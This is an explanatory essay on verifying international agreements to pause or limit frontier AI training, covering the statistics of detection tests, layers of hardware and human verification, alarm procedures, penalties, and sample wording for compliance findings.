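Suppose the verifier initially sees a 10 percent chance that the operator is violating the order. It runs a test with a 90 percent detection rate and a 3 percent false alarm rate, and the test finds nothing. Out of 1,000 operators in this position, 100 would be cheating, and the test would miss 10 of them. It would also clear 873 of the 900 honest ones. So 10 of the 883 cleared operators would be cheating, or about 1.1 percent. A second, independent test with the same rates would miss one of those 10 and clear about 847 of the honest operators, which lowers the chance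 to about 0.1 percent.

Each clean result divides the odds of a violation by 9.7, whatever the initial odds. A rival government that initially put the probability of a violation at 50 percent would lower it to about 1 percent if both tests came back clean. The verifier can therefore publish the strength of its tests and let each government apply it to its own initial estimate.

The second test helps this much only if its misses are independent of the first test's. If every cheater who passed the first test did so by replacing their chips' readings with recordings of permitted work, a second classifier that uses the same readings will clear them all again, and the chance stays at about 1.1 percent. If only half of them did this, the second test lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent, and more tests of the same readings will hardly lower it further.

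The detection rate also has to be the one for the kind of violation suspected. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected the hardest disguise in their telemetry tests 43 percent of the time. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a violation from 10 percent to only about 6 percent.

Neither test covers an undeclared site. If the original 10 percent chance of cheating consisted of 7 percent at the declared site and 3 percent at a hidden one, two clean tests would reduce the first figure to under 0.1 percent. The second would rise slightly, to 3.2 percent, because the tests would have nearly ruled out cheating at the declared site.

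A clean result is weaker evidence when the operator can choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a regime's overall detection rate is roughly that of its weakest part, although an operator might also combine small violations in several places. Suppose the verifier would detect 99 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones. If the operator would cheat only at a hidden site, a clean result everywhere lowers the chance of a violation from 10 percent to about 7 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies the search for hidden sites as the part most likely to fail as agreements cover smaller amounts of computing. It doesn't conclude that researchers should concentrate on that search, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

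### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own, including the accuracy of the operator's declarations and the absence of hidden data centers. They call the layers "largely independent" and say that together they would provide "substantial redundancy". The right-hand column below lists weaknesses that could defeat several layers at once.

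| Layer | Readiness | Weakness it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some exist, but a state could probably get around them | An incomplete list of chips |
| Network taps | Need development and testing | An incomplete list of chips; flaws in the computers that analyze the data |
| Power and other physical sensors, plus re-running declared work | Need development and testing | The same as for network taps |
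| Whistleblower programs | Could start soon | A small, loyal and closely watched team |
| Interviews | Could start soon | The same small team |
| National intelligence | Exists in major states | The same small team, though hacking and intercepted messages may still expose it |

The claim of redundancy is strongest when the evidence comes from both people and machines. A whistleblower could still expose an operator that falsified a chip's readings, and the falsification would give more people something to report. To defeat the chip's security features, the operator might need specialists to find a flaw. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and a verifier could plausibly offer many of them a way to report.

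The three layers that rely on people are less independent of one another. Developers credited 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini, but resuming a nearly finished run from a checkpoint would probably take far fewer people. If those people are loyal, whistleblower programs and interviews will both fail. AI systems that can do more of the engineering would shrink the group further.

The technical layers also share weaknesses. Chips that block forbidden work could make a hidden site useless, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. Taps and sensors may both rely on the same kind of secured computer to analyze their data, so a compromised processor could undermine both. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes having processors from separate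 supply chains repeat the same calculation and compare the results. This would reduce that risk, but it would not guard against an undeclared site.

Some checks depend on each other, so they shouldn't count as separate tests. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a worst-case limit on how much hidden computation a power reading could conceal. The limit becomes tighter if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy it should take. The verifier still can't measure how much energy the hidden work uses, because the operator chooses how to run it. An error in the re-run also makes the conclusion from the power meter wrong.

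Most of the redundancy disappears for small jobs. Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and the network taps might work for small-scale use of a frontier model, because few people would know about it and it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Only two of the six layers might therefore detect a private copy of the hypothetical model on two servers, and neither is ready.

Views differ on how much can be verified now. In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that people could verify the amount of computing power, and how it is divided between training and inference, "today or in the near future". A month later, Baker and colleagues judged that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. The more optimistic view may be right for a cooperative company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative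 says that confidential computing can already support credible claims about low-sensitivity work at a limited scale, but that extremely sensitive work will need serious investment.

The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on treaty verification with about 40 participants, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader workshop in May 2026.

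### When an alarm goes off

In the example, an alarm on the first test would raise the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 77 percent. If the operator had passed an independent test the day before, the alarm would raise the chance to only 26 percent. Both figures are too high to ignore, but neither would justify a public accusation.

Cankaya's system overview notes that a mismatch might come from cheating, a random hardware error or faulty analysis software. If the operator can always blame a malfunction, alarms won't deter it from cheating, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will collapse. Cankaya recommends finding the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on a procedure that ends by attributing the problem to error or malice.

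The verifier should first repeat the reading, preferably with a different instrument. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance of a violation to 99 percent, but a second alarm from the same classifier may not be independent, because the classifier may make the same mistake about the same permitted job. The verifier then asks the operator for an explanation. Baker and colleagues note that arms-control agreements have benefited from permanent commissions in which experts discuss such ambiguities. If the explanation fails, inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious machines, much as nuclear inspectors sometimes recount a facility's whole inventory. They might also read code that normally only automated tests would examine.

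All this has to finish before the suspected violation can achieve its purpose. A hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators could finish the invented run in about 69 hours if it was 99 percent complete. A possible timetable for that case is:

| Hours after the alarm | Step | What would close the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the reading with another instrument | No second alarm, and a known fault that explains the first |
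| 6 | Operator explains | Records that the verifier can check against another source |
| 24 | Inspectors enter | The machines are doing permitted work |
| 48 | Verifier decides | If nothing has closed the case, the machines go off |

This leaves 21 hours to carry out the decision. The timetable also needs its default outcome, because without it a cheating operator would gain by answering slowly.

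If the operator restarted the run on its original 16,000 accelerators, it would need only a little over four hours. The verifier would then have to switch off the suspicious machines before investigating. Baker and colleagues reserve such pauses for extreme cases because they are expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 16,000 accelerators for two days would cost about $1.5 million.

An international verifier must also decide whether to blame the company or its government. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government would usually notice a violation before an outsider could, so its failure to report one may indicate complicity. That failure seems like weak evidence by itself, because the government may be bad at monitoring.

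Imperfect detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If a violation is worth $100 million to an operator, the penalty must exceed about $333 million when the verifier has a 30 percent chance of catching it, or about $111 million when the chance is 90 percent. But the verifier shouldn't use severe penalties to make up for weak tests unless it can tell real violations from false alarms. Otherwise, it will sometimes penalize honest operators.

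### How much doubt is acceptable

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections were meant to help resolve cases where seismographs couldn't tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

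Neither number of inspections would have removed the doubt. If there had been 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one had been a bomb, three random inspections would have had a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 35 percent chance. Inspectors could have improved on this by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but each extra visit would also have been an opportunity to spy.

The same article argues that AI makes this conflict worse. Software that is better at detecting forbidden training can also extract more information from harmless compliance data. A series of signed reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it has better software. If a government limits what it shares, opponents of the agreement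 can use the remaining doubt to demand more access.

Lawfare describes a technical solution in which one country runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is correct, without revealing the data. This protects the model and code well, but it doesn't fully prevent the other country from piecing together secrets from many small clues. For a halt, the result can at least be very short. A daily yes or no amounts to 365 bits a year, and a data center with its power off is running no experiments that could be revealed.

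AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes inspections that would expose more confidential information. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry. The article argues that trade secrets already leak through job changes, publications and espionage, so the inspections would sacrifice less secrecy than they seem to. It concludes that governments could verify a slowdown now, without new technology.

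The proposal is persuasive for catching a team that defies its own management, but less convincing against a government that helps a company cheat, because the inspectors would rely heavily on the company's own monitoring systems. The Oxford initiative points out that a person sitting beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. AI Frontiers proposes detecting hidden projects through chip producers' records, satellite images and electricity data, which have the gaps already described.

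Others want to develop better tools before governments need them. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They argue that their preferred way of pacing AI would be impossible without preparation now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that rules for AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. One approach would put special-purpose verification hardware in each data center and run private computations in a separate facility that both sides had checked.

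Research spending has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one family of secure hardware, about as much as four days of accelerator time at the invented site. That is a modest amount to spend to have the option of an agreement, even if one is never reached.

If rival states signed an agreement today, they would probably have to switch off many sites, as the power-off rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. Inspectors inside companies could make exceptions possible, especially for an order that covers only large training runs. But if the order also bans private copies or fine-tuning, a suspicious rival seems unlikely to accept anything other than switching the sites off. Investment now would shorten the time those sites had to stay off.

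### Wording the finding

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives this example of a claim to verify: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." The claim is a good starting point for choosing tools, but a finding also needs dates, a level of confidence and a list of what the verifier didn't check. A finding of "no evidence of training" is worse, because it would be true even if the verifier had checked nothing.

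For a powered-off site, a verifier might write:

> From 9:00 on March 1 to 9:00 on March 8, no accelerator at the declared site trained or ran a model. Inspectors counted all 2,500 registered servers, and meters on all 114 panels and every backup supply showed no server load. The meters detected two running servers in all 300 trials. This finding does not cover other sites, rented accelerators, copies of the weights, or research that needs no accelerators. It lapses at 11:00 on March 8 unless the verifier renews it, and it lapses immediately if a meter stops reporting or someone breaks a seal.

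The confidence level comes from the trials, since meters with a true detection rate below 99 percent would succeed 300 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time. The finding expires after two hours unless renewed, because electricians could restore one panel in that time and start a private copy of the model. A finding limited to the large training run could last about 36 hours, the time electricians would need to reconnect its 2,000 servers. Research is among the exclusions because, as Scher argues, better algorithms can cancel out restrictions on computing power.

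If the site still serves other models, the finding has to be narrower:

> From 9:00 on March 1 to 9:00 on March 8, the training run named in the order did not continue on 400 or more accelerators at the declared site. Scheduler records, storage records, chip readings and panel meters agree. These checks had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting such a run, unless the operator falsified the records and the readings together. The verifier makes no finding about smaller jobs, including fine-tuning, or about other sites. This finding lapses at 13:00 on March 8 unless the verifier has checked new records and readings.

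The limit is 400 accelerators because the run, if it was 99 percent complete, needed about 69,000 more chip-hours, slightly more than 400 accelerators can provide in a week. A second weekly finding would have to cover both weeks and lower the limit to about 200. Otherwise, the operator could finish the run slowly without contradicting either finding. The four-hour expiry is based on how quickly all 16,000 accelerators could finish the run.

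A finding about public access can be brief:

> On March 8, the verifier requested the model at 12 public addresses from 299 randomly chosen accounts and received no answer from it. If the operator had left the model open to 1 percent of accounts, this test would have had a 95 percent chance of reaching it. The finding applies only to March 8, and the verifier did not test partner access, internal use or renamed versions.

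The verifier also needs a way to report that it doesn't know:

> The verifier has not established whether the 208 accelerators in racks 40 to 52 trained a model on March 4. The operator's explanation does not account for the readings. The racks will stay off until inspectors examine them. The earlier finding of compliance no longer covers these racks, but the verifier has not found that the operator violated the order.
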